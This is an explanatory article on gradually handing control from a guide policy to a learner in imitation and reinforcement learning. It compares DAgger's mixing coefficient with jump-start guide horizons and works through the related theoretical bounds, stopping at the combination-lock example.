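# Gradually Handing Control from a Guide Policy to a Learner: Mixing Coefficients and Guide Horizons

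## How a guide policy hands control to a learner

In guided training, a machine learns a task that takes many steps, such as driving a lap or opening a door with a robotic hand. The policy being trained is the *learner*. A second controller, the *guide policy*, acts for the learner at first and then hands over control on a schedule. The guide policy can be a human expert, an older trained policy, a hand-written script or a cautious safety controller.

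Most work on the subject uses one of two schedules. In DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, the guide chooses the action at each step with a certain probability, which falls from one round of training to the next. In jump-start reinforcement learning, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, the guide controls the first part of every attempt, and that part gets shorter as training continues. Both aim to produce a learner that can act alone, but they differ in which situations the learner meets during training and how long it must handle them without help.

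### Policies, episodes and state distributions

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action from the current state. The state is whatever describes the situation: a camera image, say, or the joint angles of a robot. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and its length in steps is the *task horizon*, T. After each step the environment may return a *reward*, a number that measures progress. Some studies add a *cost*, a second number that measures harm. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, a paper on training robotic hands, keep the two apart: the reward tracks progress with the object, the cost penalises unsafe behaviour of the hand, and a fixed limit applies to the total cost of an episode. (Proofs about imitation learning use "cost" more loosely, for any penalty on a bad action.)

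A less familiar term is the *state distribution*, which is how often each state comes up when a given policy acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step t after the policy π has acted in all the steps before it, and then average over the episode:

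$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

The subscript π shows that the state distribution depends on the policy. A cautious driver and a reckless one on the same road have different state distributions, and a policy that changes during training changes the states it will meet. In guided training, the policy that acts combines the guide and the learner. This *behaviour policy* has its own state distribution, and data from it may not resemble what the learner will face once the guide is gone.

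### Why recordings of an expert are not enough

The simplest way to use a guide is behavioural cloning, which records the expert's states and actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several reasons why the copy will be imperfect: a network too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and an expert who hesitates or overshoots.

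A mistake can move the learner into a state that the expert rarely visited, where the learner has little training data and is more likely to make another mistake. This is called *compounding error*, and in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task horizon.

Ross and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning algorithm that played it almost perfectly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right up against one. The program walked right up to obstacles and often got stuck there. Further demonstrations did not help, because the planner kept jumping early. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in current robot policies and treats DAgger as a standard remedy.

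### Why exploring alone is not enough either

A learner can also do without an expert by trying actions and keeping those that earn reward. This is reinforcement learning, and it has a different weakness, which is that it struggles when rewards are rare. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) describes a simulated hand that must open a door and receives a reward only once the door is completely open. Until then, a nearly successful attempt earns no more reward than a hopeless one, so the hand has to stumble on the entire movement by chance.

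Consider a toy task in which a learner must choose the right one of two actions at each of $T$ steps to open a lock, with no reward before the end. A learner that acts at random opens the lock with probability $1/2^T$, which is about one in a million for $T = 20$.

Exploration can also be dangerous. In *SafeExplorer*, a paper on training walking robots, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out that a fall is harmless in a simulator but can damage a real robot or injure a bystander. An *unsafe event* is a fall of this kind, a collision, a road departure or anything else that a study counts as a safety violation. A guide could keep the robot upright while the learner is still bad at balancing, but whether it does depends on the guide and on when it acts.

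### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses compounding error by collecting training examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. The *mixing coefficient*, β, is the probability that the guide chooses the action. Since the guide also supplies the correct answers in this method, papers usually call it the expert. One pass through the algorithm goes like this:

1. The behaviour policy acts for one or more episodes. At every step the expert chooses the action with probability β, and otherwise the current learner does.
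2. The expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there, whoever actually acted.
3. The new pairs of states and labels join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Supervised learning fits a new learner to the whole collection, β goes down, and the loop starts again.

Training normally begins at β = 1, so the first round consists only of expert demonstrations. At the end, Ross and colleagues keep the learner from whichever round performs best on validation. The Mario problem should now diminish, because when a learner gets stuck against an obstacle, the expert labels those states "jump".

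Papers write the behaviour policy in round $i$ as $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner. Santana explains that the formula describes a random choice of who acts, not an average of their actions. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, averaging their steering would drive straight into the tree.

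One common choice is $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$. With p = 0.5, the expert's share of the steps in successive rounds is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Ross and colleagues also give a simpler version in which β is 1 in the first round and 0 in every round after it. From round two on, the expert no longer acts but still labels every state. Lowering β therefore reduces how often the expert acts without reducing the supply of labels, which continues until training ends.

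Ross and colleagues give one reason to keep β above zero for longer, which is that the first learners are poor and wander into states that a better learner will never see, so labels there are partly wasted. Santana adds that the mixture improves safety by letting the expert intervene when the learner's output is likely to be poor. This is slightly overstated, because the expert's steps are chosen at random, regardless of what the learner is about to do. With β = 0.5 the expert takes half the steps, which probably prevents some accidents, but it is as likely to act on an easy straight as at the edge of a cliff.

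### The jump-start loop

Jump-start reinforcement learning addresses the exploration problem. The guide brings the agent to a promising place and the learner takes over from there. The number of opening steps under the guide's control is the *guide horizon*, h. The procedure of Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, runs as follows:

1. The guide acts for the first h steps of the episode.
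2. The learner acts for the remaining T − h steps.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the learner from the rewards.
4. Every so often an evaluation measures performance. When the result is good enough, h goes down, until the learner controls the whole episode.

In principle, h can start at the full task horizon. Uchendu and colleagues instead started from the average number of steps the guide needed to solve the task in their experiments, and divided that number into equal stages. For a guide that needs 100 steps and a schedule of ten stages, h would be 90 in the first stage, then 80, 70 and so on down to 0.

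The learner therefore learns the task from the end backwards. Uchendu and Xiao illustrate this with a robot arm whose guide can reach a blue block but cannot pick it up. At first the guide moves the arm to the block, so the learner only has to learn to grip it, and the reward is only a few steps away. Once the learner can grip the block, it takes over earlier. At each stage it only has to reach states from which it already knows how to finish.

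Copying the guide's network into the learner and continuing training often fails for methods that choose actions by estimating future reward, because the value estimates start out untrained and their errors degrade the copied policy. Jump-starting instead leaves the guide unchanged and uses it only to reach good starting points.

The two loops place different requirements on a guide. A DAgger expert must supply a correct action for any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never reach itself. According to Uchendu and colleagues, a jump-start guide only has to choose actions from observations of the environment and do better than random behaviour, so it can be a script or a live human. Its actions need not be good, provided that they lead to useful states. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that a guide that stands still in a maze would hold the learner back until the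 schedule removed it. Unlike basic DAgger, jump-starting needs a reward. The reward also gives the learner a chance to surpass its guide, whereas a DAgger learner trains to match the expert.

### The same share of control, three ways

Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps and the learner is to act for 10% of them. There are at least three ways to arrange this. A DAgger-style draw at every step would use β = 0.9, and a jump-start switch would use h = 90. A single draw at the start of each episode could also give the learner the whole episode one time in ten and the guide the whole episode otherwise. Neither DAgger nor jump-start reinforcement learning uses this third method, but it is a useful comparison.

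| How control passes | Unassisted runs in ten episodes | Length of a run | Where a run begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at every step, β = 0.9 | about 90 | 1.1 steps on average | anywhere in the episode |
| Switch at h = 90 | 10 | 10 steps | wherever the guide has got to after 90 steps |
| One draw per episode | 1 on average | 100 steps | the ordinary starting state |

Each row adds up to about 100 learner steps in ten episodes. The average run lasts 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1 steps because, after any learner step, the learner also takes the next step with probability 0.1.

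Suppose that a mistake causes trouble only after five steps without correction. With a draw at every step, the learner acts for five or more steps in a row in fewer than one episode in a thousand, so it almost never causes the damage and almost never gets data on where its mistake leads. With the switch at h = 90, the learner acts for ten steps in a row in every episode, but these are always the last ten. The guide still handles a hazard at step 30 until h falls below 30. With one draw per episode, the guide controls nine episodes in ten, and the learner controls the tenth from start to finish, with no correction. Only that tenth episode samples the state distribution the learner will face when it acts alone.

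Short runs keep the learner near the guide's usual states only if the guide can correct one mistake before the next happens. If it can't, nine or ten scattered mistakes in an episode can accumulate.

Drawing at random between the guide and the learner at every step also means that the guide can act in most episodes even when β is small. The learner completes an episode of T steps unaided with probability $(1-\beta)^T$, an expression that Ross and colleagues use in their proofs. For T = 100, this probability is $10^{-100}$ at β = 0.9. At β = 0.01 it is still only about 37%, so a guide that takes one step in a hundred on average acts in nearly two-thirds of episodes.

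Some algorithm variants fall between the rows of the table. Uchendu and colleagues test a version that picks h at random for every episode. Yu and colleagues also redraw h every episode, uniformly between zero and a maximum that shrinks over training, to smooth the abrupt change in state distribution when h drops from one stage to the next. If the maximum and T are both 100, the guide horizon averages 50, so the learner gets about half the steps on average from the first episode, whereas a fixed h of 100 would give it none.

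### When the guide lets go

The rule for decreasing β and h is a separate design choice, and it may matter as much for safety as the way control is shared.

A *timetable schedule*, such as DAgger's $p^{\,i-1}$, depends only on how much training has passed. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses another to train language models that carry out tasks over many turns. It sets β to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 over five rounds, so the guide keeps a majority share of control until data collection ends. Timetable schedules are easy to run and reproduce, but they lower β whether or not the learner is ready.

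A *performance-gated schedule* gives the learner more control only when measured performance passes a threshold. The main example is standard jump-start reinforcement learning. The published algorithm uses a fixed threshold, but in their experiments Uchendu and colleagues averaged the last few evaluations and gave the learner more control once this average came close enough to the best earlier average. Because this compares the learner with its own past, a learner that had levelled off at a mediocre standard could pass. The gate also measures only task performance, so a learner that succeeds often but also crashes often would pass.

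The same distinction also appears when the guide advises without taking control. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a large pretrained model suggests directions of movement to a robot's learner, and requests for its advice become less frequent as reward improves, then stop. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) compares ways to weight a teacher's signal when training a language-model agent. Some weights fall with the number of updates, while another responds to the success rates of teacher and student. These cases are useful for understanding timing, but less so for unsafe states, because the learner chooses the actions throughout.

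A *state-triggered switch* works on a much shorter timescale. It gives control to the guide in response to the current state or an event just observed. Daneshmand and colleagues define a safe region around a robot's upright posture. The learner acts inside this region, and a recovery policy takes over outside it to steer the robot back. A random draw between guide and learner cannot ensure that the guide takes over in a dangerous state, but the switch requires someone to define the region and build a recovery policy that works.

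Many systems combine these rules. Daneshmand and colleagues expand the safe region on a schedule during training, which gradually gives the learner more room. Yu and colleagues schedule the maximum guide horizon. Within that horizon, they decide who acts at each step by comparing the estimated future cost of the guide's action and of the learner's with what remains of the episode's cost limit. If the guide's action looks too costly and the learner's does not, the learner acts. This is a sensible precaution when the guide learned from old data and may be unreliable in the current situation.

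### Two questions to keep apart

Any of these schedules can be judged by how well the final learner performs alone and by how many falls or collisions occur during training, whoever is in control at the time. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. If β always stays at 1, training is exactly as safe as the guide, but the learner's own ability to act remains unknown. Without a guide, the learner may break many robots before it reaches an excellent final policy, if it ever finds the reward.

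Measurements can mix the learner's performance with the guide's. Daneshmand and colleagues distinguish the return (the total reward, with later rewards discounted) of the learner alone from the return of the learner and recovery policy together, and note that training episodes show only the combined return. This is less of a problem for them because they intend to keep the recovery policy on after training. If the guide will be removed, the learner must be tested separately without it. *Where to Start, How to Move* (2026) does this for language-model agents. During training, each attempt can begin with a replay of part of a successful example, but the evaluation sets h = 0, which leaves the whole task to the learner.

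Counts of unsafe events need the same care. When a robot trains at β = 0.9 without falling, the guide controls nine-tenths of the steps, so the absence of falls mostly reflects the guide's behavior.

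## Proofs about the mixing coefficient and compounding errors

The proofs about β concern how much worse than the expert the learner does over an episode once the expert no longer takes any actions, and how much of that gap comes from the schedule. They build on two older bounds, one for a learner that only copies recordings and one for a learner that is accurate in the states it reaches itself.

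### The quadratic bound for pure imitation

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode in which the policy π acts. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so J lies between 0 and T. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

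The argument is short if the expert is deterministic. We can run the learner and the expert from the same starting state, with the same randomness in the environment. They stay in the same state until they first disagree, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After that, the training error gives no information about the learner, which in the worst case incurs the full cost of 1 at each of the at most T remaining steps. The extra cost is therefore at most $T\sum_t \epsilon_t$, which equals $T^2\epsilon$ because the $\epsilon_t$ average to ε.

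The quadratic growth can really happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output and errs with probability ε when that output was correct. Its expected number of mistakes over T steps is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula applies to a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which one slip inverts every later answer until another slip inverts them back. With ε = 0.001, it gives 4.7 mistakes for T = 100 and 17.7 for T = 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If someone corrected the program's input after every step, it would make only 0.1 mistakes for T = 100 and 0.2 for T = 200.

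### The linear bound and the price of one mistake

Now measure ε on the learner's own states instead. To bound the cost in this case, Ross and colleagues imagine a series of hybrid policies in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. (This is a jump-start in reverse, and it exists only in the proof.) At t = 0 the hybrid is the expert, and at t = T it is the learner. Moving from t − 1 to t changes only who acts at step t. If the two agree there, nothing changes. If they disagree, the total cost rises by at most some amount u. Adding up all T changes gives

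$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here, u is the most that a single wrong action can increase the remaining cost, over all the states the learner reaches, if the expert controls every later step.

Suppose T = 100 and ε = 0.001. A car drifts out of its lane after a mistake, and the expert needs five steps to bring it back, at a cost of at most 1 each. Then u = 5, and the bound on the extra cost is 0.5, compared with 10 from the quadratic formula. Now suppose the mistake instead puts the car in a ditch on the first step, and even the expert can't get it out. All 100 steps incur the full cost of 1, so u = 100 and the linear formula also gives 10. The improvement disappears exactly when a mistake can't be undone, which matters for safety because a fall or collision that ends the episode is such a mistake.

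The two values of ε are also different quantities. A learner that errs in one state out of a thousand along the expert's path may err in one out of ten elsewhere. The linear bound is useful only with a training method that makes the error small in the states the learner visits, which DAgger and its predecessors try to do.

Ross and Bagnell's most direct method, forward training, fits a separate policy for each step of the episode, starting with the first. Each policy trains on the states that the earlier policies produce, so the state distributions in training and deployment match by construction. However, an episode of T steps requires T policies, and training cannot stop early because the later steps would have no policy.

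### Earlier methods that mixed policies

The alternative is to keep one policy and change it slowly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, which improves a policy using rewards instead of an expert's labels. Each round produces a new policy and gives it a small probability α of acting at each step, while the old mixture acts with probability 1 − α. α is kept small because estimates made under one policy are only reliable for policies with a similar state distribution. *Safe Policy Iteration* points out that similar policies are guaranteed to have similar state distributions.

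*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) applied the idea to problems such as labelling the words of a sentence in order. Its algorithm, SEARN, starts from a policy that already performs well on the training data and mixes in trained classifiers round by round. Good performance on the classification problems then implies good performance on the whole sequence. But the guarantee requires a very small mixing coefficient. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), it holds for α = 1/T³ after at most $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, which is about 48,000 rounds for a sequence of 20 labels. By then the initial policy chooses each label with a probability of about 1/T², or one in 400, so it still acts in roughly one sequence in twenty.

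SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) is Ross and Bagnell's version for imitation. It begins with the expert always acting. In round n, a classifier learns to imitate the expert in the states the current mixture visits, and takes over $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of probability from the expert. After n rounds, the expert acts with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. When training ends, the algorithm removes the expert and scales up the classifiers' probabilities so that they add to one.

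The proof for SMILe requires α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T. Ignoring constants, that means α = 1/22,500 and about 113,000 rounds for T = 150. After 20 rounds, the expert would still take 99.9% of the steps. In experiments, Ross and colleagues used α = 0.1, far above what the proof allows. The proofs require such small changes because a change of size α affects an episode with probability roughly αT. Unless α is well below 1/T, the new mixture may visit states quite different from those in its training data.

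The final policy is also awkward because it draws one of the trained classifiers at random at every step, and some are worse than others. SMILe most often draws the first classifier, which was trained only on the expert's states. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, this classifier is used in 11% of the steps and the newest in 1.5%. Ross and colleagues warn that a controller like this may be unstable. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online history of such results, labels conservative policy iteration "Randomized" and a later method, policy search by dynamic programming, "Derandomized".

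### DAgger's lemma

DAgger uses the mixture only to collect data, and its learner is a single policy. This leaves a gap for the proof to close, because the training states come from the mixture $\pi_i$ while the learner $\hat\pi_i$ will face its own. Lemma 4.1 of Ross and colleagues bounds the distance between the two state distributions:

$$\lVert d_{\pi_i} - d_{\hat\pi_i} \rVert_1 \le 2T\beta_i$$

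The left side adds up the absolute differences in how often each state comes up under the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they share no states.

To prove the lemma, ask whether the expert acts at all. With probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$ it never does, and such an episode is exactly one the learner would have produced alone. Let d be the state distribution in all the other episodes. Then

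$$d_{\pi_i} = (1-\beta_i)^T d_{\hat\pi_i} + \left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right) d$$

Subtracting $d_{\hat\pi_i}$ from both sides leaves $1-(1-\beta_i)^T$ times the difference between d and $d_{\hat\pi_i}$. That difference is at most 2, and $(1-\beta_i)^T$ is at least $1-T\beta_i$, which gives the result.

Since the distance can never exceed 2, the lemma is informative only when β is below 1/T. For an episode of 150 steps, that threshold is about 0.0067. The lemma is therefore uninformative if the expert acts in 1% of the steps, even though most people would call that schedule nearly finished.

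The same reasoning also covers a state-triggered switch, provided that takeovers have become rare. Given the same random outcomes, a run with the guide and a run without it coincide until the guide first acts, so the distance is at most twice the probability that the guide acts during the episode. This bound does not help with a guide horizon, because the guide acts at the start of every episode until h reaches zero.

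### DAgger's theorem

Ross and colleagues derive a guarantee for the learner from the lemma by treating training as a repeated prediction game. In each round the algorithm proposes a learner, and the states collected in that round determine its loss. *Regret* is the average loss of these learners minus the average loss of the single policy that was best in hindsight. An algorithm has *no regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

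DAgger fits each new learner to all the data so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. Its average regret goes to zero if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning* (Merel, Carlson and colleagues, 2015) applied the theory to brain-computer interfaces, where a decoder turns neural activity into movements of a cursor or an arm. For a linear decoder with squared loss, the total regret of follow-the-leader after K reaching movements grows only as log K. With a moving average that gradually forgets old data, total regret grows in proportion to K, so the average regret does not go to zero.

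Theorem 4.1 uses the following quantities, where ℓ is the training loss and N the number of rounds:

- $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, on the states that the mixtures visited.
- $\gamma_N$ is the average regret.
- $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in one state.
- $n_\beta$ is the last round in which β is above 1/T, assuming that β never rises.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the N learners satisfies

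$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N + \frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\left[n_\beta + T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\beta_i\right]$$

The left side is the learner's loss in its own states, which is the quantity the linear bound needs.

The proof starts from the fact that the best learner is at least as good as the average one. By the lemma, replacing each learner's own states with those of its mixture changes the expected loss by at most $2\ell_{\max}T\beta_i$. In the early rounds, where $T\beta_i$ exceeds 1, Ross and colleagues use the bound $2\ell_{\max}$ instead. The average loss in the mixtures' states is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, by the definition of regret. The remaining term is the schedule penalty, which has one unit for each round up to $n_\beta$ and $T\beta_i$ units for each later round.

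Each round contributes at most $T\beta_i$ units, so the whole penalty is at most $2\ell_{\max}T$ times the average of β over all rounds. If that average tends to zero, so does the penalty. The theorem places no other condition on the schedule. This condition is weak because β can fall quickly or slowly, as long as the expert's share of all training eventually becomes negligible.

### The penalty in numbers

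The condition is about the limit, but real training runs are short. The table gives the penalty for T = 150 as a multiple of $\ell_{\max}$. The first column, with 20 rounds, roughly matches the setting of Ross and colleagues' Mario experiments.

| Schedule | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 in round one, then 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.5^(i−1) | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
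| β = 0.9^(i−1) | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 in round one, then 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

In the first row, only round one counts, so the penalty is 2/20. When β halves every round, it is 0.0078 in round eight, just above 1/150, so $n_\beta = 8$. The later rounds add $150 \times 0.0078 \approx 1.17$, and the penalty is $(2/20) \times 9.17 = 0.92$. When β falls by a tenth each round, it is still 0.135 in round 20, so every round counts in full and the penalty is 2. The bound is then uninformative, because the loss can't exceed $\ell_{\max}$. This schedule stays above 1/T through round 48 and needs more than 1,100 rounds to reach the penalty of 2/20 that the first row has after 20.

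In the last row, β has a permanent floor of 0.001, so every round adds another 0.15 units and the penalty settles at 0.3 however long training lasts. A floor above 1/T is worse because it keeps the penalty at 2. The schedule for language-model agents that stops at β = 0.6 has such a floor for any task longer than one step. It may still train a good agent, but this theorem can't be used to explain why.

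The penalty applies at every step, so if the loss counts disagreements with the expert ($\ell_{\max} = 1$), a penalty of 0.1 allows 15 extra disagreements in an episode of 150 steps. Reducing this to one takes 300 rounds with the first schedule, about 2,750 with the halving schedule and about 17,000 with the slowest one. This is why Ross and colleagues require the number of rounds to grow in proportion to $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee a final cost of $J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant.

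This pessimism comes partly from the proof, which uses a ceiling of $2\ell_{\max}$, twice the most the loss can change. A tighter calculation would halve every number in the table but leave the order of the schedules the same.

### What the theorem leaves out

Among these schedules, the theorem's penalty is smallest for the one that withdraws the expert after round one. A plain behavioural clone then controls whole episodes in round two, and its only guarantee is the quadratic one. If the clone drives into a wall, the states before the crash simply count as training data in the theorem. The bound has no term for harm during training, so ranking schedules by this penalty favours withdrawing the expert early, even though concern about accidents would often favour keeping it longer.

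The theorem also treats $\epsilon_N$ as given, although it depends on the schedule. With a high β, the data come mostly from the expert's usual states, where a low loss is easy to reach and uninformative. With β = 0, an early learner may fill the dataset with examples of one situation. In the Mario experiments, the halving schedule did slightly better than immediate withdrawal, possibly because the expert freed Mario from obstacles and let him reach more varied states. Yet the penalty is larger for the halving schedule, 0.92 against 0.10.

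Lemma 4.1 also depends on combining the two policies by a random draw, which sometimes leaves the learner in control for a whole episode. Merel and colleagues discuss the assisted decoders common in brain-computer interfaces, which instead add the two actions together with weights β and 1 − β. The guide then influences every step, so no episode belongs to the learner alone and the probability $(1-\beta)^T$ has no meaning. They state a variant of the theorem for their setting, also with a term for the assistance. In general, though, a bound for blended actions needs some assumption about how strongly small changes in action affect later states.

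The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. With only m episodes per round, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ has an additional term of $\ell_{\max}\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/(mN)}$. For 33 episodes in each of 20 rounds and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.095$\ell_{\max}$, nearly as much as the penalty for immediate withdrawal. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes DAgger's bounds as results that depend on no-regret learning and on a low loss being achievable in the visited states, rather than as guarantees for finite data. The guarantee covers the best of the N learners, or one drawn at random for each episode, but not necessarily the last.

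### When interaction beats plain imitation

For more than a decade, the contrast between T² and T was the standard theoretical argument for interactive training. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still states that algorithms with access to an interactive expert or a simulator can produce better imitators than those with recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than it looked.

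They study behavioural cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gives to the expert's action. Most practitioners use this loss already. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert, and the total reward of an episode is at most R. After n demonstrations, with probability 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

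$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The task horizon T does not appear explicitly, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as in the best results for DAgger.

The proof avoids compounding by measuring error over whole episodes. The probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode is the same whichever of them acts, because they follow the same path up to the first disagreement. An error rate measured on the expert's episodes therefore applies unchanged to the learner's. Training with the log loss reduces this episode-level error at a rate of $\log|\Pi|/n$, whereas the older analysis bounded the error per step at that rate and then multiplied by T. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which takes ε as given and does not describe how quickly it falls with more demonstrations.

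Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction does not always improve on this result. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where the loss from a mistake is only u = 1. Every algorithm, interactive or not, falls short by at least a constant times T/n on some version of the task. If the expert acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² in the worst case, and again interaction does not help.

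These results depend on several conditions, and interaction regains its value when they fail:

- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as an ordinary neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| itself grows with T, the quadratic term returns for cloning, and a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R by the often much smaller u.
- The first part of the expert's behaviour must not be needlessly hard to copy. In one two-step construction the expert's first action is random and very complicated, but any mistake is easy to correct at step two. DAgger learns the correction from a handful of episodes, while cloning has to learn the complicated part.
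- The set of policies must contain the expert. If the best available policy still errs at some rate per step, the ordinary cloning bound multiplies that rate by RT.

In guided training, the last condition often fails. The expert in the Mario experiments was a planner with access to the game's internal state, while the learner received only image features. Merel and colleagues note that their expert has access to the target of a movement and the decoder doesn't, so no decoder can match it exactly. Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly satisfied the condition by giving the learner the same network design as the expert. Longer episodes did not make the imitation noticeably worse on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. They did make it worse on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the expert's rule becoming more complex as the sequence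 gets longer.

Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which DAgger has no advantage but a learner that explores more does. They add a state that the expert never enters but that immediately reveals which policy the expert follows. An algorithm that deliberately visits this state learns the task in a few episodes. DAgger does not search for such a state, and its shortfall is again of order T/n.

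All these comparisons count whole demonstrations, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels. Their algorithm, Stagger, lets the learner run an episode and picks one of its states at random. It then asks the expert for the right action in that state and updates immediately. The expert never acts, so β is 0 throughout. After M labels the shortfall is of order $uT\log|\Pi|/M$. If an interactive label costs k times as much as one step of a recording, the same budget buys kM/T recorded episodes, and the guarantee for cloning becomes $RT\log|\Pi|/(kM)$. Interaction has the better guarantee when k is well below R/u. With R = 100 and u = 5, R/u is 20, so interaction could have the better guarantee even if labels cost several times as much as recorded steps. When a mistake cannot be undone, u approaches R, and the advantage disappears for the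 same reason as in the original linear bound.

Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per episode. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. They also analyse a version called Warm-Stagger, which first discards every policy that contradicts a set of recordings and then requests labels. Warm-Stagger resembles DAgger with β = 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either data source alone, and they construct an example in which combining the two sources requires fewer labels than using either alone.

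### Continuous actions

All the bounds based on counting disagreements assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly, which is possible for pressing a button but not for setting a steering angle. A learner that is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step, so ε = 1 and both older bounds become useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a smooth function from enough examples and still have a disagreement rate of 1. The log-loss result of Foster and colleagues also depends on exact matching, so it does not give cloning a useful guarantee here.

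If error is instead measured as the distance between actions, it can compound far worse than quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which small disturbances die out exponentially, with or without the expert acting, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. A learner can reach a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states after n demonstrations. But for any algorithm that learns only from recordings and returns a similarly simple policy, there is a system on which the policy's error when run is at least of order $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200.

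Imitation is difficult here because the recordings fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates well makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow at every step. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

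Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies can avoid the lower bound by committing to a sequence of actions at a time or by choosing among distinct options at random. Plain cloning can also avoid it if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual path. If the system is unstable by itself, however, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. These limits describe worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no harm from longer episodes on the walking task, which also has continuous actions.

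A DAgger learner, by contrast, can ask the expert about the states it has drifted into. Lemma 4.1 still holds, because it only involves counting random draws, and so does Theorem 4.1 for any bounded, strongly convex loss. But u, the cost added by one wrong action, needs to be replaced. When the expert steadies the system after any small push, an argument from Simchowitz and colleagues implies that this added cost is at most proportional to the size of the error. Substituting this into the proof of the linear bound gives an extra cost proportional to T times the learner's average error in its own states, with no exponential factor. However, their argument also requires the cost to change gradually with the state and the action, which rules out a collision penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact.

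## Proofs about the guide horizon and exploration

In jump-start reinforcement learning, the learner receives rewards instead of labels, so the proofs about the guide horizon h concern how many episodes the learner needs and how much a guide can reduce that number.

### The combination lock

The *combination lock* is the standard hard case for exploration. Uchendu and colleagues adapt it from a 1993 example by Koenig and Simmons. Each step has one good state and two possible actions. The right action leads to the next good state, and the wrong one leads to a dead end with no way back. The right action in the last good state earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. At T = 20, a random learner earns the reward about once in a million attempts.

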